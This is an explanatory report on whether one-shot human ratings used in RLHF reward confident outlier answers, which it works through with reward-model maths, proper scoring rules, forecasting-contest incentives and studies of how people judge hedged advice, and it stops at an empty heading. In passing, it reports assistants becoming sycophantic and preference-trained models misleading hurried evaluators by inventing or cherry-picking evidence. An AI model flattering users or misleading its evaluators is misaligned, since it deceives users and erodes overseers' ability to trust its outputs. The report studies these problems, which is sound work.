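# Do one-shot human ratings reward confident outlier answers over hedged consensus ones?

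## What is being compared: tone, content and three kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a second model that predicts them, and adjust the assistant to give more answers of the kind people picked. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can say which of two explanations is clearer, though few could write a formula for a clear explanation. But anything that sways people's choices affects the training, including how sure an answer sounds.

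Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the central bank will cut its interest rate next month, when most economists expect no cut and put the chance of one at about 20%. The assistant could answer in four ways.

| | Common view | Unusual view |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | "I'm certain the bank will hold its rate." | "I'm certain the bank will cut its rate." |
| **Hedged** | "I'm not sure, but I think the bank will hold its rate." | "I'm not sure, but I think the bank will cut its rate." |

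The rows differ in tone. A certainty marker, such as "I'm certain", raises the stated certainty, and a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowers it. A plain statement, such as "The bank will hold its rate", has neither. The columns differ in content. A consensus answer makes the claim that most informed sources would make, and an outlier answer makes a different claim, whatever its tone.

People who worry that ratings reward boldness usually compare the confident outlier answer (top right) with the hedged consensus one (bottom left). Those answers differ in both tone and content. If raters prefer the certain cut to the hesitant hold, they may like certainty, they may like surprise, or they may like one enough to forgive the other. Finding out which requires varying one thing at a time, by comparing two answers from the same column to isolate tone or two from the same row to isolate content.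 The evidence on tone and the evidence on content point in different directions, so both questions have to be answered before the combined one can be.

### What makes a rating one-shot

A one-shot rating is a person's judgement of one exchange, usually a choice between two answers. The rater sees only that exchange, chooses before anyone knows how the answers turned out, and loses nothing by choosing badly. These three features need not occur together.

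*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that comes close to having all three. Crowd workers typed a message to an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic, saw two replies, and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue from. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with dead web links. Workers were paid by the task or by the hour, and the researchers did not filter them by the quality of their choices. For an experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) told crowd workers not to check facts against outside sources.

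Each feature removes a different check on an overconfident answer. With a single exchange, the rater has no track record to compare with the words "I'm certain", and can't tell a source that is always certain from one that rarely is. Without the outcome, the rater scores the consequences they expect, and those expectations come partly from the answer itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this foresight in *RLHS*. A shopper whom a chatbot has wrongly assured that a television has 8K resolution will rate the chatbot well until the television arrives. Feedback given after the outcome is known is called hindsight feedback.

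People have more reason to check an answer when they will bear the consequences if it is wrong. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that their paid labelers were not the users who had written the prompts. If a labeler backs a wrong answer about interest rates, any effect on a mortgage falls on the user.

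In commercial products, these features don't always occur together. ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update used those ratings as an extra training signal. These users have a stake in the advice and may have used the assistant for months, but they often rate a response before they can tell whether its advice works. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the error to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

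This report compares one-shot ratings with two other kinds of feedback. Repeated-interaction feedback comes from a person who has dealt with the same source many times and can remember how well it did. A scored outcome is either a score that someone gives after learning the truth or the result of acting on the answer.

| | Exchanges behind the judgement | Outcome known? | Does a wrong choice cost the judge anything? |
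|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot rating | One | No | Usually not |
| Repeated-interaction feedback | Many, with the same source | Often, for earlier answers | Usually, if the judge acted on them |
| Scored outcome | One is enough | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Rater with a reference answer | One | Yes, if the reference is right | Usually not |

The last row is hard to classify because a grader with an answer key, like a crowd worker, sees one exchange and has nothing at stake. Their grade belongs with scored outcomes because they know the truth, which is what the crowd worker most lacks.

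Two graders with the same answer key could teach an assistant opposite lessons about bluffing if they score confidence differently. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. By contrast, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point rubric that gives 1 to a confident and entirely wrong answer, 2 to an unconfident and entirely wrong one, and 3 to "I don't know".

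The answer key can also be based on the consensus. Where experts disagree or later change their minds, an outlier answer is then marked wrong even if it is right. For a question like the one about the central bank, no key exists until the bank has met.

### How comparisons become training

The second model, the one that predicts people's choices, is the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

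P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

This step discards a good deal of information. The crowd workers of Bai and colleagues could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A mild preference based on a reply's assured tone therefore counted as much as a strong preference based on correctness. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what the one number has to cover, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. Lambert also notes in the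 book that the winning answer need not be correct. The rater preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

Under the formula, tone and content can also have opposite effects on an answer's reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sure tone adds 0.4 and an unusual claim subtracts 0.6. The certain cut's reward is then 0.2 lower than the hesitant hold's, and it wins 45% of the comparisons between them. The confident outlier loses more often than it wins, even though raters in this example reward confidence.

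Next, developers train the assistant to earn higher rewards. They also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because an assistant that chases the reward without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible result of this trade-off has an exact form:

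new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. In Lambert's proof, dividing the objective by −β turns it into the KL divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z. Since log Z doesn't depend on the new model, the best model is the one that brings the divergence to its minimum of zero, which happens only when the model equals the right-hand side. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and notes that control theorists had reached the same form by 2007.

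The size of β determines how much training amplifies a mild preference. Suppose the starting model produces a sure version and a hedged version of the same claim equally often. If raters pick the sure version 60% of the time, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. With β at 1, the optimal assistant also gives the sure version 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the sure version appears 98% of the time. Actual training runs only approximate this optimum, so the arithmetic is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

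The mechanism doesn't inherently favour confidence. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately.

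### Calibration, the Brier score and confidence bias

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 80% confidence and eight come true, the confidence matched the results. If only five come true, the forecaster looks overconfident, and if all ten do, underconfident. But ten is a small sample. Even when 80% is the correct probability for every forecast, exactly eight of ten independent forecasts will come true only about three times in ten. Calibration is therefore a property of a long record, not of a single answer, so a rater who sees one exchange cannot reward it directly.

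A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If half the events in a set happen, someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are more likely. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. In the ten-forecast example with eight successes, the forecaster who said 80% each time scores 0.04 eight times and 0.64 twice, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who said 100% each time would score 0 eight times and 1 twice, for an average of 0.20.

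If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states q, the score they should expect is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the probability they believe. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. (A contest that pays only for first place can lack it.)

To score the tone of the four answers about the central bank, we can read "I'm certain" as 100% and "I'm not sure, but I think" as 60%, though the 60% is a guess because hedges carry no fixed number. If the true chance of a hold is 80%, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.20 for the sure consensus answer, 0.20 for the hedged consensus answer, 0.32 for the hedged outlier and 0.80 for the sure outlier. The two consensus answers tie because 60% is as far below the true chance as 100% is above it. Hedging doesn't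 in itself improve such a score, and hedging too much worsens it as much as hedging too little.

Confidence bias is a preference for surer-sounding answers that remains when the answers being compared are equally correct. Correctness has to be held equal because surer answers may be right more often. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. If one hedged and one unhedged answer are drawn independently from that pool and exactly one is right, the unhedged answer is the right one about 73% of the time. It is therefore sensible for a rater who knows nothing about the subject, and has only the hedging to go on, to pick the unhedged answer.

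But that evidence is thin. In the study, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the unhedged answers were plain statements or mildly qualified ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words such as "definitely", so the study offers little evidence on whether such words deserve the same trust.

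*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an unbiased grader who can do the task should rank answers, from best to worst: correct without a hedge, correct with a hedge, wrong with a hedge, and wrong without a hedge. Preferring the direct version of a correct answer is therefore no great fault, because the hedge only makes good information harder to use. A more telling test is to show raters the same false claim with and without a hedge and record which version they prefer. Some raters will pick the direct version because they have learned that confident answers are more often right. That habit misleads them here, because both versions make the same claim and the confident one is no more likely to be true.

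## The argument that a single comparison rewards boldness

The usual case for expecting one-shot ratings to reward boldness has four premises:

1. Raters often cannot check whether an answer is right.
2. When they cannot check, they take a confident tone as a sign of quality.
3. Nobody lowers the rating later if the confident answer turns out to be wrong.
4. Training makes the assistant produce more of whatever raters favour.

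If all four premises hold, the assistant will end up sounding more confident than it should. But the premises give raters no reason to prefer unusual claims, so the claim that ratings also favour outlier answers needs a separate argument, which forecasting contests seem to provide.

### What would defeat each premise

How well raters can check an answer depends on the task and the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and gave engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge a program. After preference training, the share of answers that the readers misjudged rose from 41–43% to 48–59%, where guessing would give 50%, and the share of programs that the students misjudged rose from 31% to 46%. Evaluators also approved 6 to 14 percentage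 points more of the outputs, although correctness barely improved. The models were small, and they won approval partly by inventing or cherry-picking evidence, so the experiment shows that hurried raters can be persuaded, but not that tone persuades them.

Other raters did better in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), which planted factual errors in one of each pair of long answers. Non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. On the same pairs, a simple AI judge agreed with the answer key 63% of the time, and 81% once it could search the web. The premise might not hold at all for raters with good enough tools. Testing this would mean checking whether they catch errors as often in confident answers as in hedged ones.

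The second premise would be false if raters who could not check a claim preferred it with a hedge, or had no preference between the hedged and unhedged versions. The term "confidence bias" is often used more loosely. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a fluent wrong answer that raters prefer, but a fluent answer can be full of hedges. The textbook also notes that people may want caution when safety is at stake and dislike it in casual conversation, so the premise could hold for some prompts and fail for others.

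A one-shot rating by definition comes before the outcome, so the third premise fails only if developers add something, such as a second score after the event or training on a proper scoring rule. Penalizing raters for mistakes is a weaker remedy. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and they still misjudged about 40% of answers before preference training began.

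On the fourth premise there is a theorem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied assistants that agree with users' false beliefs, but their result covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Take a confident tone as the trait. If a share s of the starting model's answers to a prompt sound sure, ideal training changes that share by

s(1 − s) × (M_sure − M_hedged) / Z

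where M is the average of exp(reward / β) among answers of each kind, and β and Z are the penalty constant and the normalising number from the training formula. When the penalty is heavy, the sign depends simply on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. It makes no difference why the reward is higher. If sure answers earn more because they are more often right, training will still make the assistant sound sure more often.

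The factor s(1 − s) makes the effect small when the model already gives one kind of answer nearly every time. In the earlier example with β at 1, a 60% preference for the sure version moved an assistant from 50% sure answers to 60%. Starting from 99%, the same preference moves it only to 99.3%.

Raters must also share a preference for certainty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that distortions in ratings can survive training and grow, and that shared distortions are the ones likely to show up in the assistant's behaviour. If half the raters liked certainty and the other half disliked it just as strongly, the reward model would learn little preference either way. The premise would also fail if reward models scored confident and hedged versions of an answer alike, or if assistants sounded no more confident after training.

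### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

The argument from contests starts with the Brier score and shows how a prize for first place spoils its reward for honesty. The earlier formula for the expected score, where a forecaster believes p and reports q, comes from weighting the two possible losses, (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

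In the expected Brier score, only the term (q − p)² depends on the report q, and it is zero only when q equals p, which proves that the score is proper. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) adds that, when p is the true probability, p(1 − p) is the same for everyone who answers a given question. The expected gap between two contestants' scores then depends only on how far each one's reports are from the true probabilities.

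A scoring rule can check answers against the truth and still be improper, meaning that it can reward people for misreporting their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for a correct verdict on a program given with 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with a 60% chance of being right would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers knew that the rule was improper and wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

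### Two contestants

Now suppose the forecaster with the better Brier score wins a prize and the loser gets nothing. The event has a true chance of 0.6, and a rival reports 0.6.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.2401 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 50% (a tie, split evenly) |
| 0.61 | 0.2401 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | 60% |

Any report above the rival's 0.6 is closer to the truth whenever the event happens, so 0.61 and 1.00 win equally often. The contest does not penalize the extra 0.16 of expected loss from reporting 1.00. A report below 0.6 wins only when the event doesn't happen. With two contestants, a contestant therefore gains by exaggerating the probability of the more likely outcome, and a contrarian does worse than someone who copies the rival. If the rival responds by going higher, both end up at 1.00, where neither can gain by moving.

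Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found the same pull towards 0 and 1 in forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else. They point out that this can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which the forecasters disagree, with one believing an event has a 0.8 chance and the other 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

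Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data science platform. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning the prize. With two contestants, each one's chance is half of (1 + the rival's Brier loss − the contestant's own Brier loss). Against a rival who reports 0.6, reporting 1.00 now wins 42% of the time on average, and reporting 0.6 wins 50%. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used such a mechanism, which they attribute partly to the randomness.

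This fits the central bank example poorly, even if a rater's comparison worked like a contest. Suppose the hesitant answer gives a hold a 60% chance, while the actual chance is 80%. An answer certain of a hold would beat it 80% of the time, and an answer certain of a cut would beat it only 20% of the time. A two-way contest therefore rewards the confident consensus answer, not the confident outlier.

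### Larger fields

With more contestants, dissenting can raise a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose ten rivals all report 1.0 on the event with a 0.6 chance. A newcomer who also reports 1.0 ties with them whatever happens, and so has a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. A newcomer who reports 0 wins alone whenever the event fails to happen, which is 40% of the time. A report of 0.99 would do just as well against these rivals, but another dissenter could undercut it with 0.98, and so on down to 0.

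This holds even with few contestants. Joining two rivals at 1.0 wins a third of the time, which is already worse than 40%. Suppose contestants forecast whether the central bank will cut rates, and a cut has a 20% chance. If everyone else is certain of a hold, forecasting a certain cut gives a better chance of winning than joining them once there are six contestants.

The advantage shrinks as others dissent too. With eleven contestants, no one can gain by switching sides once seven report 1.0 and four report 0. Each of the seven then wins 8.6% of the time, and each of the four wins 10%. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, prove a general version of this result for contestants who share the same beliefs. In a large enough field, every report is 0 or 1, and the split between them approaches the event's real probabilities. About two contestants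 in five will report certainty in an outcome that all of them think unlikely. If it happens, the winner will look brilliant despite having known no more than the losers.

Luck affects who wins even when all forecasters report their beliefs honestly. Using simulations, Aldous (2019, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*) found that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than one would expect to be among the best forecasters, although the more accurate of two contestants will probably score better.

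### Private evidence, reputation and playing safe

Forecasters usually know different things, and that changes how far they exaggerate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who share a common estimate and also have private evidence. Suppose everyone starts from an estimate of 2% economic growth, one forecaster's own evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%, but in a large winner-take-all contest, she forecasts 3.24% in the model. Going slightly above 3% barely lowers her chance of being right, and she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won.

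Concern for reputation has the opposite effect. If the audience takes forecasts at face value and later compares them with actual growth, the forecaster does best to say 2.5%. If she said 3%, the audience would infer that her evidence pointed to 4%, which she expects to be too high. When she says 2.5%, they infer that it pointed to 3%, her best guess, so she appears better informed. If the audience recognizes this strategy, forecasts become vaguer but are no longer systematically shaded. The empirical studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite mostly find exaggeration, as the contest model predicts.

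Exaggeration can even help whoever collects the forecasts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, show that the average of competitive forecasts can be more accurate than the average of honest ones. In the growth example, if the truth is 4% and a large crowd's private evidence averages 4%, honest forecasts average 3%, because every forecaster mixes in the same shared 2% and the average gives it too much weight. Competitive forecasts average 3.24%. But this helps someone who averages many forecasts, and a person asking an assistant for advice usually reads one answer.

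A contestant who is far ahead has a reason to hedge instead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers an expert who knows the true chance of every event, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. Suppose that in each of 32 events her favoured outcome has a 90% chance. If she reports 90%, she loses when ten or more of her favourites fail, roughly once in 1,200 contests. If she reports 70%, she loses only when at least 13 fail, less than once in 100,000. Reporting 70% raises her expected total scoring loss from 2.88 to 4.16, but she cares only about coming first. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a team that slows the game down to protect its lead, while the team that is behind tries long shots.

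### Ranking several answers and keeping the best

Some developers ask raters to rank several answers, which looks more like the eleven-way contest, but whether it works the same way depends on how they use the ranking. If they split it into pairs for the Bradley-Terry model, second place out of eleven still counts as nine wins. The lone forecaster at 0 beats all ten rivals 40% of the time and loses to all ten otherwise, so she wins 40% of her pairs on average. If she joined the crowd, she would tie with them, and each tie would count as half a win, or 50%. The reward for dissent disappears because it depended on counting only first place.

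In best-of-N selection, the assistant drafts N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so only first place counts. But the same assistant writes every draft, so it loses nothing when ten similar drafts compete with one another. Unusual answers therefore need a different advantage here, namely scores that vary more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of drafts make the consensus claim and always score 1. The other 20% make an outlier claim, and a quarter of those score 2 while the rest score 0. An outlier draft loses to a consensus draft three times out of four. With two drafts, the selected answer is an outlier 12% of the time, down from 20% without selection. With 16 drafts the figure is 56%, because at least one of them probably scores 2. Shapira and colleagues' theorem on best-of-N follows the same logic: as N grows, selection depends increasingly on which answers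 score at the very top of the range. Whether unusual answers have such uneven scores is an empirical question, and it depends partly on how much raters like familiar text.

### Outcomes and appearances

All the contests above are scored against what actually happened. A forecaster who claims certainty loses when the event goes the other way, and a lone dissenter wins only when she turns out to be right. In a one-shot rating, the rater picks the answer that looks better at the time, and no outcome is checked later, so the probabilities in the contest examples can't be used to predict ratings.

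Exaggerating in tone may be more attractive when the rater never learns the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole in which the audience never learns the truth. In that model, people who know their own ability exaggerate because better-informed people tend to hold views further from the common estimate, so a bold view looks like a sign of ability. The model comes closer than any contest to supporting the claim that ratings reward confident outliers, but it requires an audience that treats distance from the common view as evidence of skill.

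An audience can just as reasonably draw the opposite inference and take agreement with its own beliefs as a sign of quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, argue that news outlets slant reports towards what their customers already believe for this reason. The bias weakens when customers have independent evidence of the truth.

The same reasoning applies to a rater who puts the chance of a hold at 80%. Suppose she thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. An expert would say "hold" 74% of the time and a guesser 50%, so she should put the chance that the source is an expert at about 60% after hearing "hold" and 34% after hearing "cut". She therefore has good reason to rate the outlier lower, even though she can't check it and doesn't dislike unusual answers. If the bank then cuts, the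 chance of being an expert rises to 64% for the source that said "cut" and falls to 17% for the one that said "hold", but she has already given her rating.

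## What human raters do with hedges and certainty

The case against one-shot ratings assumes that raters who can't check an answer take a confident tone as a sign of quality. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, studied a version of this assumption by showing college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds of them said they would rather hire that adviser, although both had been right about the same number of stocks.

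Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. An adviser counts as right if the forecast is on the correct side of 50%, so advisers who give a stock a 70% and a 95% chance of rising are both right if it rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers each call 16 of 24 stocks correctly, one always with 70% confidence and the other always with 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.30, where lower is better, so students who hire the second adviser get the worse forecaster. In the third experiment, students also credited the more confident adviser with more correct calls.

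The experiments show that people can prefer a high probability to a moderate one. Both advisers gave numbers, however, and neither said "I'm not sure", so the experiments don't show how people react to a hedge.

### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the world

An adviser can express doubt about their own knowledge ("I'm not sure") or about the event ("there is a 57% chance"). Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Most participants received advice on that day's basketball or baseball games and predicted the results. In the rating studies, participants also rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

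The set-up comes close to a one-shot rating. The researchers told participants that each piece of advice came from a different person, and the participants judged it before the game. Unlike most crowd workers, they earned more if their own predictions came true. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets, so an adviser who said "I am not sure" was no worse than the others. The economist's blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the results for each wording:

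| Wording | Rating compared with less qualified advice |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am X% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am very confident that the Cubs will win" | Higher (one study) |

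Participants also didn't mark down advice that gave a range, such as a forecast that two teams would score between 197 and 217 points, or advice that called one team "more likely" to win. They were no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions.

"Probably" was the exception, because it lowered the rating even though it describes the game rather than the adviser. Vagueness alone can't explain this, since "more likely" is just as vague and didn't lower the rating. People may hear "probably" as "I'm not sure" because it is so often used to back off a claim, but the ratings aren't enough to confirm this.

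The results also fit with Price and Stone's better than they first appear to. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons found that the preference for uncertain advice grew as the stated probability increased. People may prefer a stated probability to a flat prediction and still prefer 95% to 70%.

### Is the side-by-side format to blame?

In two further studies by Gaertig and Simmons, most participants preferred hedged advice even when they could compare it directly with unhedged advice. They chose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. The uncertain adviser was chosen by 82.4% of participants when presented second and 83.8% when presented first.

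That is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing between two answers inherently favours certainty. If raters comparing two AI answers penalize hedges, the cause is more likely to be how the answers express doubt, what the question is about or who the raters are. But the choice studies tested hedges that gave approximate chances or said "more likely", which had also done well when rated separately. The studies don't rule out that a side-by-side comparison makes "I'm not sure" look worse than it does alone.

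An assistant that believes there is an 80% chance the central bank will hold could say so. The evidence from sport suggests raters would like that answer at least as much as "The bank will hold" and more than "I'm not sure, but I think the bank will hold". It also has the best expected Brier score of any answer, 0.16, compared with 0.20 for certainty (lower is better). The hedge that raters punish also scores badly, so their preferences agree with the proper scoring rule in this case.

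It is less clear whether this carries over to questions of fact, which people often ask assistants. Everyone knows that a baseball game could go either way, so a 57% forecast can show that the adviser understands the game. But the capital of Mauritania is not a matter of chance, so an assistant that gives Nouakchott a 57% chance of being the capital has admitted that it doesn't know.

### Intervals, and people who distrust certainty

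People's ratings of an adviser could differ from their willingness to follow the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured that willingness in 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 people. Participants first predicted a number, usually about a game, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in an American football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and could earn a bonus for a more accurate submission.

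In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the interval were more likely to side with the adviser, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The result didn't depend on the quality of the advice, the width of the interval, or whether people knew the adviser's track record. Two of the studies let participants adjust their number instead of choosing. Someone who first predicted 60 points, saw a forecast of 45 and settled on 50 had moved 10 of the 15 points towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.67.

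Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people check their own guess against an interval and defer to the advice when their guess falls outside it. People can't check a guess against a hedge such as "I'm not sure", so the intervals may have persuaded them for a reason that has little to do with tone. The earlier research that Gaertig and Simmons review is also mixed. Radzevick and Moore found in 2011 that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

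Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Palmeira and Heath (2025, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. People who did poorly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, both when they judged one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. This reversal disappeared when the context suggested that it was easy to be certain about the outcome. That supports the worry about questions of fact, since even reflective raters may expect certainty about something like the name of a capital city.

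Thoughtfulness in general doesn't seem to protect people from the heuristic. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly. The two results can both be right, because enjoying thought and resisting a tempting answer are different traits, and this finding came from a single experiment. Still, a developer who wants raters less swayed by confidence can't simply recruit people who enjoy thinking hard.

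Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisers could even gain by lowering their average confidence if they varied it more. A rater who sees only one exchange can't notice this variation.

### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges and certainty markers in four public datasets of paired texts, with one text marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers had trained an open-source reward model on these datasets, which include OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and summaries, and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

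| | Share of rejected texts | Share of chosen texts | How often a text with the phrase was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 5.02% | 4.47% | 47% |
| Certainty marker | 2.95% | 2.72% | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected text. Certainty markers were slightly less common in chosen texts than in rejected ones. Zhou and colleagues had expected them to be more common, as they would be if raters rewarded declared certainty. In head-to-head comparisons, raters preferred texts with hedges 8% less often than texts with certainty markers and 9% less often than plain texts. They also preferred plain texts to texts with certainty markers, by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against hedges but not in favour of certainty.

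These differences are small and don't fit a single scale. Plain texts beat certain ones by 9 percentage points, and certain ones beat hedged ones by 8, so the Bradley-Terry model would predict that plain texts beat hedged ones by about 17 points, but the gap is only 9. The texts also differ in accuracy, length and other ways besides tone, and a long text can contain a hedge about a minor detail. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of the labels may not reflect a person's choice. The counts show the direction of the raters' preference more reliably than its strength.

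Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that raters punish doubt without rewarding certainty because plain statements already sound certain. They asked 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on replies with certainty markers, such as "I'm certain", nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones nearly as often, so the markers added little. When the opening words contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

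Training can amplify even a mild penalty for hedging. Suppose that hedging alone explains why hedged texts won only 47% of their comparisons. Under the training formula given earlier, with β at 0.1, an assistant that began by hedging half its answers would end up hedging about 24% of them. By the same calculation, the share of its answers containing certainty markers would fall from half to about 31%. On these figures, training would favour plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones, although plain statements can be overconfident too.

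### How much one label means

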